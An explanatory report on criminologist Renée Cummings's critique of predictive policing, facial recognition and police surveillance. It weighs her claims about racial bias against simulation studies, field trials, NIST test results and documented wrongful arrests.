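# Renée Cummings on predictive policing, surveillance and algorithmic bias in law enforcement

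## Who is Renée Cummings, and which police technologies does she discuss?

Renée Cummings is a criminologist and data ethicist from Trinidad and Tobago who teaches at the University of Virginia (UVA). She argues that police records reflect a long history of racial discrimination, and that software built on those records carries the discrimination into present decisions. She often discusses predictive policing, the use of data and algorithms to estimate where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved, so that police can act beforehand. She also discusses facial recognition and police surveillance in general. Several American cities have dropped or banned the best-known prediction programmes since 2019, but police still forecast crime, often with newer software and under other names.

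### Career and posts

Cummings started out as a journalist and broadcaster. The T&T Guardian, a Trinidadian newspaper, describes her as the first female sportscaster in the Caribbean. In New York, she earned degrees at Hunter College, including a master's in rehabilitation and substance abuse counselling, and then a master's in criminal justice at John Jay College. She says in John Jay College's *Alumna Renée Cummings ’06 Advances Social Justice* that she wanted to know what brings people into the justice system and whether it treats those with addictions fairly.

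She then worked for about a decade as an international consultant, training police officers, magistrates and other officials. She specialised in homicide investigation and in reducing gun and gang violence. She also founded Criminal Justice Intelligence Inc., which works with Caribbean governments on crime prevention and helps them use new technology for it, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Algorithmic Force* (2021). In Trinidad she became a regular public commentator on crime. The T&T Guardian (2011) interviewed her during that year's state of emergency. According to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Criminologist backs CoP* (2018), she asked a sceptical audience to give a new police commissioner time to try his strategies and told them that mandatory curfews could be counterproductive.

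The consulting led her to algorithms. She kept seeing the phrase "algorithmic decision-making system" in reports and research studies, and found that it referred to risk assessment tools. These tools use facts such as criminal history to score how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend, and judges and parole boards consult the scores. Cummings concluded that the tools overestimated the risk and kept people from getting parole, and that those people could not have understood how officials were reaching decisions about them. She then began to look at algorithms in policing, she said in Carnegie Council's podcast *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, & the Rule of Law* (2021). Because she formed her criticism on scores for individuals, it may not apply to a map of where car thefts are likely.

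UVA's School of Data Science appointed her its first data activist in residence in October 2020, a post in which she also lectured on the ethics of big data. By early 2023 she was a professor of practice there. The T&T Guardian of 28 June 2026 lists her as still holding that post, and as a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and co-director of its AI Equity Lab. Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the lab, introduced Cummings as her co-chair at a December 2024 event, according to the transcript (Brookings, 2025). Cummings is also a senior fellow at the think tank All Tech Is Human. Brookings still lists her on an advisory board of the Carnegie Council, but this is out of date, since Carnegie Council's *Renée Cummings* lists her as a former member.

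Cummings advises the police as well as criticising them. The T&T Guardian reports in a profile that she helps law enforcement agencies around the world understand new technologies, but it does not name the agencies or describe the advice. Her earlier training work is better documented. When she visited Grand Rapids, Michigan, in November 2022 to speak about bias in data, she held discussions with the chief of police and the head of the local NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that data science was "critical for the advancement of the criminal justice system", but complained that police were using it without enough ethical scrutiny.

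### What kind of record she has left

Cummings speaks much more than she publishes. She has discussed policing in podcasts, interviews, press comments and social media posts, and at a National Academies workshop in June 2024. She has also discussed it in lectures, including a September 2021 talk on police data for Virginia State University and a keynote at Roanoke College that Cardinal News (2024) covered. Columbia University's *Renee Cummings* describes a project for a book and a documentary on AI and criminal justice.

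Cummings appears to have published no empirical study of any policing tool. The nearest thing is the "algorithmic force score", a rating of the impact of a police force's surveillance and AI tools. Two of her students began building it in 2021 and had not yet tested it when the university announced it. Evidence on whether a forecast is accurate, or whether it burdens Black neighbourhoods more than others, therefore has to come from other people. Cummings contributes experience of training police and an argument about where their data comes from.

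Interviews are also less precise than a paper would have to be. In the 2021 podcast, she said that algorithms in the justice system were "creating zombie predictions", but she didn't define the phrase or name the system she had in mind. The date of a remark also matters, since one from 2021 is about the products of that time. Her record also includes support for data-driven methods. After Trinidad and Tobago declared a state of emergency in March 2026, she complained in a post that the authorities were neglecting proven, data-driven ways of reducing murders, according to *Criminologist*, a report by the radio station 103FM.

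### The tools

Specialists disagree about what counts as predictive policing. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, defined it broadly enough to cover almost anything that tells police more about people or places before a crime happens. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) records that David Weisburd, the criminologist who chaired the planning of the 2024 workshop, complained about the lack of a shared definition. In practice, most programmes forecast either where crime will happen or who will be involved.

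Place-based prediction forecasts which locations will have crime in a given period. Its best-known product is PredPol, developed by the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the computer scientist George Mohler. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began to use it in 2011. PredPol used the type, location and time of past crimes, and relied on the "near repeat effect", the tendency of one crime to bring a spike of similar crimes in the same area. Officers saw a map of their beat on a screen, with boxes of 500 by 500 feet marking places at higher risk of car theft or theft from cars during the shift. They could then spend their uncommitted time in those boxes.

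Other place-based methods use more than crime reports. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a survey of the field, covers both PredPol and Risk Terrain Modeling, which the Rutgers criminologists Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy developed. Their model combines crime data with the physical and social features of a place and gives each area a risk value. It does not forecast when a crime will happen, so it is less useful for directing patrols and more useful for deciding which places to change. In a New Jersey project on shootings, the features that indicated risk included retail businesses, drug arrests and the addresses of known gang members. Although the output is a map, the data on arrests and gang members depend on earlier police judgements about people.

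In a Facebook post from early 2026, Cummings attacked the habit in Trinidad and Tobago of calling whole communities hot spots. Criminologists use the term for a very small area where crime is concentrated well above the usual level, and she wrote that it belongs to addresses, intersections and street segments. 103FM covered the post in *Criminologist Slams ‘Hot-Spot’ Crime Strategy as Stigmatizing and Ineffective*. PredPol's boxes, each about the size of a city block, are much closer to her definition than the "zones" she objected to.

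Person-based prediction scores or ranks individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering a crime. The LAPD's version, Operation LASER, drew on field interview cards, traffic citations, arrest reports and criminal histories. People received points for a violent crime conviction, a known gang affiliation, an arrest for possessing a handgun, or simply for contacts with the police. The department ranked them and circulated "Chronic Offender Bulletins" so that patrol officers knew whom to watch.

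The Sheriff's Office in Pasco County, Florida, gave people points for arrests and for mere suspicion, and added more for anyone who appeared in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or witness. Analysts then reviewed the scores and chose "prolific offenders" for closer attention. London's Metropolitan Police kept a Gangs Matrix, which rated people red, amber or green by their supposed likelihood of gang violence. Before 2019, roughly 38% of those on it were rated green and had a risk score of zero. Officers were more than twice as likely to stop and search people on the Matrix as people outside it. This does not prove that being listed caused the stops, since officers may already have been watching the same people.

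Gunshot detection systems use microphones placed around a neighbourhood. When they pick up a bang, software classifies whether it was a gunshot and estimates where it came from, so that officers can go there without waiting for a call. ShotSpotter is the product mentioned most often. The system that Wilmington, North Carolina, adopted combined gunshot detection with forecasting. According to the University of Virginia's *A Closer Look at Artificial Intelligence-Inspired Policing Technologies*, it recommended a "next best action" to patrol officers based on their location, past crime records, the time of day, and housing and population density.

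Licence plate readers are cameras that photograph passing vehicles. Software reads the plate number from each picture, records the time and place, and checks the number against lists of stolen or wanted cars. A match prompts officers to stop the car. Mistakes can be dangerous. The Vera Institute of Justice's *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards* reports that police arrested innocent people at gunpoint after a reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. Where police keep the records, they can also work out a driver's movements over weeks or months, and a newer kind of prediction relies on this.

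Cummings told John Jay College that facial recognition was the "number one" surveillance technology she had seen in communities of colour. The technology compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns a list of possible matches.

### The first programmes and their decline

The idea of predictive policing took hold in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the LAPD, worked with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. Jillian Snider traces the federal funding in *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 analysis from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2009, the National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies to develop predictive models. Two years later it backed programmes in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, and brought in the RAND Corporation to evaluate them. Supporters hoped that an algorithm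 would find patterns analysts missed and assign officers more objectively than tradition or instinct did. Chicago became known for its Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of involvement in a shooting. Los Angeles ran PredPol and Operation LASER at the same time.

Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019 after an internal audit found gross inconsistencies in how officers applied it. The department dropped PredPol in spring 2020, after years of local resistance and national criticism over racial bias. Chicago also closed its list. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, attributes the closures in both cities to limited effectiveness and "significant demonstrated bias". The LASER audit found a different problem, the inconsistent use of a points system, which is an administrative failure. That finding does not show whether the scores were racially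 skewed or the forecasts accurate.

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing technology, and in January 2021 Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban both predictive policing and biometric surveillance. Elsewhere, programmes ended because of lawsuits, regulators and lapsed contracts. *Beyond Explanation (2026)*, a collection of legal and public challenges to algorithms, includes a $105,000 settlement in Pasco County in 2024, the end of the sheriff's programme there, and Chicago's decision that year not to renew its ShotSpotter contract. The Metropolitan Police has also discontinued the Gangs Matrix. The University of Queensland (2026) recounts that Britain's data protection regulator had criticised it for labelling young Black men as high-risk on the basis of flawed scoring.

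All this changed police practice less than the headlines suggest. *Five Ethical Challenges*, written shortly after the Californian bans, found that more departments were using data-driven methods than ever before. PredPol's maker, by then renamed Geolitica, advertised that its software helped to protect about one in thirty people in the United States. This is the company's own figure, but it does not suggest a collapse. The LAPD had listed "enhancing data-driven policing" as the first activity in its 2019–2021 plan for reducing crime, although it dropped both of its famous programmes during that period.

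### Forecasting in 2026

By 2024 police agencies had largely stopped using the phrase "predictive policing". Weisburd thought this was partly because of public criticism, but he pointed out that police chiefs still have to decide where to send patrols. Nancy La Vigne of the National Institute of Justice told the same workshop that police would keep using data to make that decision even if they gave up predictive algorithms. She wanted more attention to what officers do once they arrive where they are sent.

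Police departments now often get AI as part of software they buy for other work. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, describes American forces using it to draft reports, analyse evidence and manage material from body cameras and case files. Most of these uses don't involve prediction, but forecasting can accompany them, as ShotSpotter's patrol recommendations did in Wilmington. In Britain, *Policing and AI*, from the research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists transcription, report writing and predicting crime hot spots among the uses police are already trying out. Such forecasting is probably harder for outsiders to notice than PredPol was, because it may not be a separate product with its own name and contract for a city council to argue over.

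In 2025 the Associated Press journalists Byron Tau and Garance Burke revealed that the US Border Patrol uses AI to scan its licence plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and pick out vehicles for officers to pull over. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, thinks such stops are becoming more common. He also cites a woman who was on a road trip through several states in September 2025 when an officer stopped her because her driving pattern had triggered a flag. This is a single account, and the officer said they were with the FBI, so the stop may not have involved the Border Patrol's system.

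In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted a report by Joseph Cox of 404 Media. Cox found that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass what they find to local police, who then stop drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime. Operation LASER gave people points largely for a criminal record or earlier dealings with the police, whereas a driver can come to the Border Patrol's attention by taking an unusual route.

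## Why does she say that predictive policing entrenches racial bias, and does the evidence support her?

Cummings's argument starts with the origins of police data. She told the Carnegie Council in July 2021 that the American justice system inherited a history of enslavement, colonisation and racism, and that "these past relationships are coded into our data sets". Developers then use these old records to build new technology. She wants them to ask who collected the data, when and why, and which communities are affected.

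In her account, the developers also treat poverty, social exclusion and spatial isolation as "data points for risk". Cummings thinks the same data show that a community needs education, psychological support and other resources, but the police read them as a forecast of crime and send officers. She says those officers arrest the same people as before, although "we may be arresting them earlier and at a different street corner".

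She was blunter about race in an interview with Turner Lee (2022) for the Brookings podcast *TechTank*. She said that algorithms in criminal justice are colliding with America's "race-based laws", which designers build into their systems, perhaps subconsciously. Biometric Update's *AI bias poorly understood, activists warn* quotes her describing the result as "Blackness as a data point for risk". This can happen even if the software has no field for race. PredPol had none, and according to the news site The Markup (2021), the company argued that leaving race out removed any possibility of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive models.

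At the 2024 National Academies workshop, Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University explained why leaving race out of a model may not be enough to prevent discrimination. She said that segregation had concentrated social problems in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods. Police then patrolled those neighbourhoods more heavily, and their stops and arrests became crime data. In a segregated city, an address is therefore a proxy, or stand-in, for race, so a model that uses only locations can still reproduce racial discrimination.

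Cummings also objects to the choice of crimes that predictive tools target. She would consider it fairer if developers built tools for "crimes in the suites", meaning white-collar crime and corruption. Few place-based tools do this, partly because a passing patrol car may deter a car thief but won't deter someone falsifying invoices.

Her account fits some tools better than others. Poverty could affect PredPol's forecasts only through the crime records, whereas Risk Terrain Modeling uses social features directly. Her complaint about arresting the same people seems to fit Operation LASER best, because it gave people points for earlier contact with the police.

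She also conflates three claims that need different evidence: that police data are biased, that the algorithm adds its own bias, and that policing gets worse as a result. If an algorithm only passes on the bias in the records, a department that drops the software but keeps using the records will still have that bias.

### Are the police data biased?

To answer this, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) found one for drug use in Oakland, California, and published a simulation in 2016. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes how they applied a national health survey on drug use to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that resembled the city's real population. This gave them an estimated number of drug users for each 150-by-150-metre square.

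Drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police records of drug crime were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had about 200 times more recorded drug arrests than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and at other groups at about 1.5 times the white rate.

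No police force acted on these forecasts, and PredPol said it used neither drug offences nor arrests. Isaac replies that in emails from 2012 and 2013 the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes it could predict. His main defence of studying drug crime is that it was the only crime with a good independent survey. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, although that includes parties and nightclubs.

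The simulation is good evidence that Oakland's drug records were a poor guide to drug use, but it provides much less evidence about burglary. Officers have wide discretion over whom to search for drugs, whereas a burglary usually enters the records because the victim rings the police.

Victims' reports have their own bias, however. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey that asked residents whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. They gave the forecasting model only the reported crimes. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts where people reported more, so some places would have received too many patrols and others too few.

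The American evidence on who reports crime is mixed. Isaac cites a long-running national survey in which non-white victims were less likely to go to the police. He also cites a study that estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. But Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim were reported most often, at 44%, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. Where distrust keeps people from calling, a model based on their reports would send too few officers to their neighbourhoods, which is the opposite of what Cummings describes.

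Richardson also told the workshop about a 2021 analysis of PredPol's real forecasts, which found that predictions became more numerous as the Black and Latino share of the population rose. They also clustered around public housing and low-income households. The analysis can't show how much of this pattern came from biased records and how much from real differences in crime, because it had no equivalent of Oakland's drug survey.

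### Does the algorithm add bias of its own?

The usual argument is that predictive policing entrenches racial bias through a feedback loop, in which predictions direct patrols, patrols record more crime where they go, and those records shape the next predictions. The effect of this loop depends heavily on the rule for sending patrols, as a small example shows.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. One patrol goes out each day and records one crime wherever it goes. If it always goes to the district with more records, it goes to A every day. After 100 days, A has 160 of the 200 records, or 80%, and the data seem to confirm that A is more dangerous.

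Now suppose the patrol chooses at random in proportion to the records, so that on the first day it has a 60% chance of going to A. A's share will rise in some runs and fall in others, but its expected value stays at 60%, so on average the old bias neither grows nor goes away.

Reports from residents can dilute the bias. Suppose the original data also include 100 reports, split equally because crime is equal. A then starts with 110 of 200 records, or 55%.

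| Records at the start (A and B) | Where the patrol goes | A's share after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | Always to the district with more records | 80% |
| 60 and 40 | In proportion to the records | 60% on average |
| 110 and 90, with residents' reports | Always to the district with more records | 70% |
| 110 and 90, with residents' reports | In proportion to the records | 55% on average |

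The dilution depends on people in A and B being equally likely to call the police. If people in B were half as likely to call, the 100 reports would split about 67 to 33. A would then start with 63.5% of the records, so the reports would have made the bias worse.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem mathematically with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for an area. An officer draws a ball, patrols that area and returns the ball, adding another of the same colour if there is a crime to record. When two areas have equal crime, the long-run result depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour were there at the start, so the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

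In their best-known result, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in another, and the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. The starting records don't affect this outcome, so the loop here magnifies a small real gap in crime rather than the effects of past discrimination. The outcome is a mathematical limit, which patrols would approach extremely slowly with rates this close.

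Ensign and colleagues also tried the model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, with old records gradually expiring. The two areas with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model eventually sent every patrol there.

Resident reports reduced the problem without removing it, and the size of the remaining error depends on the figures. For the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, if accurate reports get the same weight as crimes that officers discover, the formula gives the quieter area 46.4% of patrols, when its correct share is 47.6%. That error is small, but the researchers' simulations of PredPol itself showed runaway feedback even with many reports.

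The researchers proposed filtering the data that goes into the software without changing the software itself. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there from the data. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the correct level. The correction assumes that both reported and discovered crimes reflect actual crime, which the researchers doubted.

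Lum and Isaac had tested feedback more simply, by adding a 20% chance that officers would find extra crime in the places they targeted. The algorithm became increasingly confident in predicting crime there. Their main finding, though, was about the police records. HRDAG says any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the Oakland data, and that the study was not a criticism of PredPol in particular.

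In the most useful recent test, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with the older method it was meant to improve on, hot spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. They tried eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents' reports counted.

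PredPol had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' average share of police in five of the eight settings, and it was the most accurate method in seven. But patrols became more uneven across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six with a map of the past month's crime and three with a map based on a longer history. A department that judged the software on its first few months could therefore rate it too highly.

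The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the researchers gave PredPol. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it included all recorded crimes. This contradicts the view that the software always works against Black residents, but it supports Cummings's complaint about the choice of crimes, since that choice can decide which neighbourhoods the police watch.

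Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that had happened, and assumed that people everywhere were equally likely to report crime. The simulation therefore excludes the bias that worries Cummings most. It also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If officers deter burglars, recorded crime in a targeted area may fall, which may weaken the feedback loop.

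### Do policing outcomes get worse?

The main experiment on this question ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. Brantingham and Mohler developed PredPol, so they were assessing their own method.

Each day, the algorithm and a human analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map where burglary, car theft or theft from cars seemed likely. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. The comparison covered 510 days.

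The racial mix of arrests barely changed. In Southwest division, Black people made up 66% of Black, Latino and white arrestees on the analysts' days and 67% on the algorithm's days. Across the three divisions, the difference was not significant (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not rise significantly in any division either.

Arrests inside the boxes rose by amounts ranging from about two-thirds to slightly more than double. The researchers attributed this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, and calculated arrests as a share of reported crimes. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted because the algorithm was used there on fewer days.

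| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This adjustment is reasonable if recorded crime is a fair measure of crime, but critics dispute that it is. The arrest counts inside the boxes are also small. Black arrests there rose from 82 to 182 across the divisions, and white arrests rose from 20 to 32. The researchers found no significant racial difference, but with so few white arrests they could easily have missed a moderate one.

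Because the trial only tested whether the algorithm did worse than the analysts, it cannot show that either was free of inherited bias. The analysts worked for the same department and used its data and intelligence. If both methods sent officers to neighbourhoods that the police had long treated unfairly, the trial could find the same racial mix of arrests under each. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. In a typical year, the Los Angeles police made about 1.5 million contacts with the public, of which only 1.6% were arrests.

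Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring what happens to people inside the boxes. She studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes, so Jabri could compare places that officers had been told to patrol with similar places that no longer appeared on their maps.

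Jabri found that serious crime fell in the boxes, while racial disparities in arrests grew. For serious violent crime, the gap widened because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose. The study is a working paper about one place, but it is the best support here for Cummings's claim about outcomes. Jabri's explanation differs from Cummings's, though. Jabri compared places with similar predicted risk, so biased crime records are unlikely to explain the result. She thinks the more likely explanation is how officers treat people once they know they are in a box.

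## What does she say about facial recognition and surveillance, and is she right?

Cummings made most of her claims about surveillance in 2021. That July, she told the Carnegie Council that people should have had a serious conversation about racism in policing when facial recognition was new. She thought this would have prevented a technology that "pretended that those things did not exist". She also complained that the police were getting tools that had started out as entertainment.

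When the University of Virginia announced her students' work on police technology, she said that police, national security and defence agencies were spending heavily on surveillance tools "with little oversight" of their effect on communities and privacy. She also warned that these tools were changing the rules of citizenship, so the public should have a say in where the technology goes. She didn't say which rules, but she most likely meant those on how much the state is allowed to know about people it doesn't suspect of anything.

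Researchers can't test how facial recognition would have turned out with a better discussion at the start, but they can check whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces and whether the police use it carefully.

### How a facial recognition search works

A search starts with a photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with those of the faces in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. Depending on the system, it returns either every face that scores above a set threshold or only the highest scorers. An examiner reviews these candidates and either rejects them all or picks out a likely match. A likely match gives the detective a lead, which still needs checking against other evidence.

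A similarity score describes how alike two photographs are on a facial recognition system's own scale, but it is easily misread as the chance that the person is the suspect. Software used by the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, gave a 93% score to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the crime, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. An innocent person can score highly if the real culprit isn't in the database.

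Errors also add up over a large database. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. At a rate of one in a million, a million such comparisons produce one false match on average. If the rate is ten times higher for one group, a million comparisons within that group produce ten. Raising the similarity score required for a match reduces false matches, but the software will then miss more of the people the police are looking for.

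### Who gets misidentified?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests facial recognition algorithms. At a March 2024 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *March Briefing* (2024), two witnesses drew opposite conclusions from its results. Bertram Lee, a technology policy expert, said NIST had found Clearview AI's algorithm more than 400 times as likely to misidentify Black women over 65 as white men aged 20 to 35. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder and its chief executive at the time, said absolute accuracy mattered more than differences between groups. He said the algorithm was 99% accurate for every group and could pick the right face out of 12 million photographs 99.85% of the time.

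Both of them could be right. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million for the young white men and 400 in a million for the older Black women. The software would then be right in more than 99.9% of comparisons between different people in both groups, but a million such comparisons would produce, on average, one false match for the men and 400 for the women. Ton-That's 99.85% figure applies to people who are in the database, and when the culprit isn't in it, every candidate the software returns is wrong.

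Lee's figure compares groups that differ in age, sex and race all at once, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to race. It also describes only one algorithm, in late 2023. Covering Dillon's lawsuit, which was filed in June 2026, Biometric Update reported that most algorithms had shown bias in NIST's tests, but that the top-ranked ones had very low differences between groups in the latest round. It gave no breakdown by race or sex. The technical part of Cummings's criticism is therefore probably less true of the best current software than it was in 2021, although a police force may be using older software, and on a blurry picture.

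The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counts people whom American police have wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial* listed 14 in April 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) reported 15 by June.

The count should probably now be at least 16. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to go ahead in November 2026. Police had arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition* does not list Kentucky among the states with known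 cases, so the June figure does not seem to include him.

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, but the ACLU doesn't give an exact number. At least three are white: Dillon, Kimberlee Williams and Jason Killinger. This pattern could arise because the software makes more false matches among Black people, because police run more searches for Black suspects, or because they search collections of mugshots in which Black people are overrepresented. Separating these explanations would require the number of searches by race, as well as the number of arrests.

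The true total is likely higher, because a suspect may never find out that the police used facial recognition. Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland when officers arrested her in 2021 on warrants from there. Yu and Wessler say a bank's investigator had emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that facial recognition software had identified her, but told two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized". Detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought the two women looked similar. Williams spent six months in jail, and the ACLU says the police concealed the search from the court.

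Asking a witness to confirm a match is often a poor safeguard too. The software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so an innocent person it selects will tend to look more like the culprit than the others in a photo lineup. The witness then picks that person, and police treat the choice as independent confirmation. At least seven of the wrongful arrests happened this way.

### Would better accuracy be enough?

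Police and vendors defended the technology at the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights hearing mainly by describing the crimes it helps solve. Ton-That told the commissioners about a man who had filmed himself abusing a seven-year-old girl. His face appeared for about a second. Clearview found one photograph online with him in the background, which gave investigators a city and an employer. They used these to find his name and gather enough evidence for a search warrant, and he is now serving 35 years. In another case, a public defender used Clearview to find a man who had pulled the defendant from a crashed car. The rescuer's testimony showed that the defendant had been the passenger, and prosecutors dropped a manslaughter charge.

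Ton-That also argued that accurate facial recognition could reduce bias, because without it police circulate a description that usually includes the suspect's race and then question many innocent people who fit it. This is plausible, but he gave no figures on stops before and after a force adopted the software. He added that Clearview searches photographs from the public internet instead of only mugshots, so it doesn't concentrate on people with arrest records. That spreads the risk of a false match more evenly, but it also puts many more people in the database, which produces more false matches unless the false match rate falls enough to compensate.

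Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief of the Miami police, said artificial intelligence helps police back up anonymous tips that would otherwise lead nowhere. Miami solved about 45% of its murders for most of his career and 71% in 2023. His figures can't show how much the technology contributed. He also credited his officers and staff, and detectives had fewer cases to work on because the city had 31 murders in 2023, compared with 69 in 2004.

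The same hearing produced good evidence for Cummings's complaint about oversight. Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had studied seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial and non-profit facial recognition services. Their staff ran about 60,000 searches before anyone required them to take training. Only three of the seven had policies specifically on civil rights and civil liberties for the technology. Some officials did not at first recognise that photographs count as personal information. The Department of Homeland Security has since issued a policy. The Justice Department, which declined to attend the hearing, had issued interim guidance by then.

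More accurate software would address Cummings's concern about unequal errors and give police fewer false leads. But many of the wrongful arrests also depended on an officer ignoring something obvious. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the suspect. In Reno, Nevada, an officer testified that the department routinely accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) describes officers there treating a list of candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

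Written policy doesn't necessarily prevent this. Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that his local police department allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads, and that the detective relied on it anyway. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge was only deciding whether the case could continue, so the detective may still win. Better software could make this problem worse, because officers have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

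### Surveillance that works as designed

Making facial recognition more accurate does not help when the harm comes from identifying someone correctly. The AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition technology* includes an allegation by Nicole Cleland, a legal observer. She says that a Border Patrol agent stopped her while she was driving near Minneapolis in January 2026, addressed her by name and told her that agents had used facial recognition to identify her. If her account is right, the software identified her correctly. Three days later the government revoked her membership of two trusted-traveller programmes, which she considers retaliation.

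Licence plate readers raise the same issue on a larger scale, since they record every passing car. The main American supplier is Flock Safety, which says more than 6,000 communities use its cameras. Police rarely publish the locations, but in November 2025 a federal judge unsealed a list of 614 cameras in Hampton Roads, a region of Virginia that includes Norfolk and Virginia Beach. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) maps these cameras against the racial makeup and poverty level of each neighbourhood.

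WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely than white* (2026) reports that majority-Black census tracts had four times as many cameras as majority-white ones, and that high-poverty areas had more than double the number in low-poverty areas. Ludwig's *In Virginia, Racism and Redlining Are Fueling a Flock Camera Backlash* (2026) reports that about 80% of majority-Black tracts had at least one camera, compared with fewer than 40% of majority-white tracts.

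Some of the more striking local figures are weaker. Ludwig writes that Black residents of Virginia Beach are 7.6 times as likely as white residents to live in a tract with a camera, but that number matches a comparison of tracts, not people. Police had put cameras in one of the city's two majority-Black tracts (50%) and in five of its 76 majority-white tracts (6.6%). With only two majority-Black tracts, a single camera could change the result completely.

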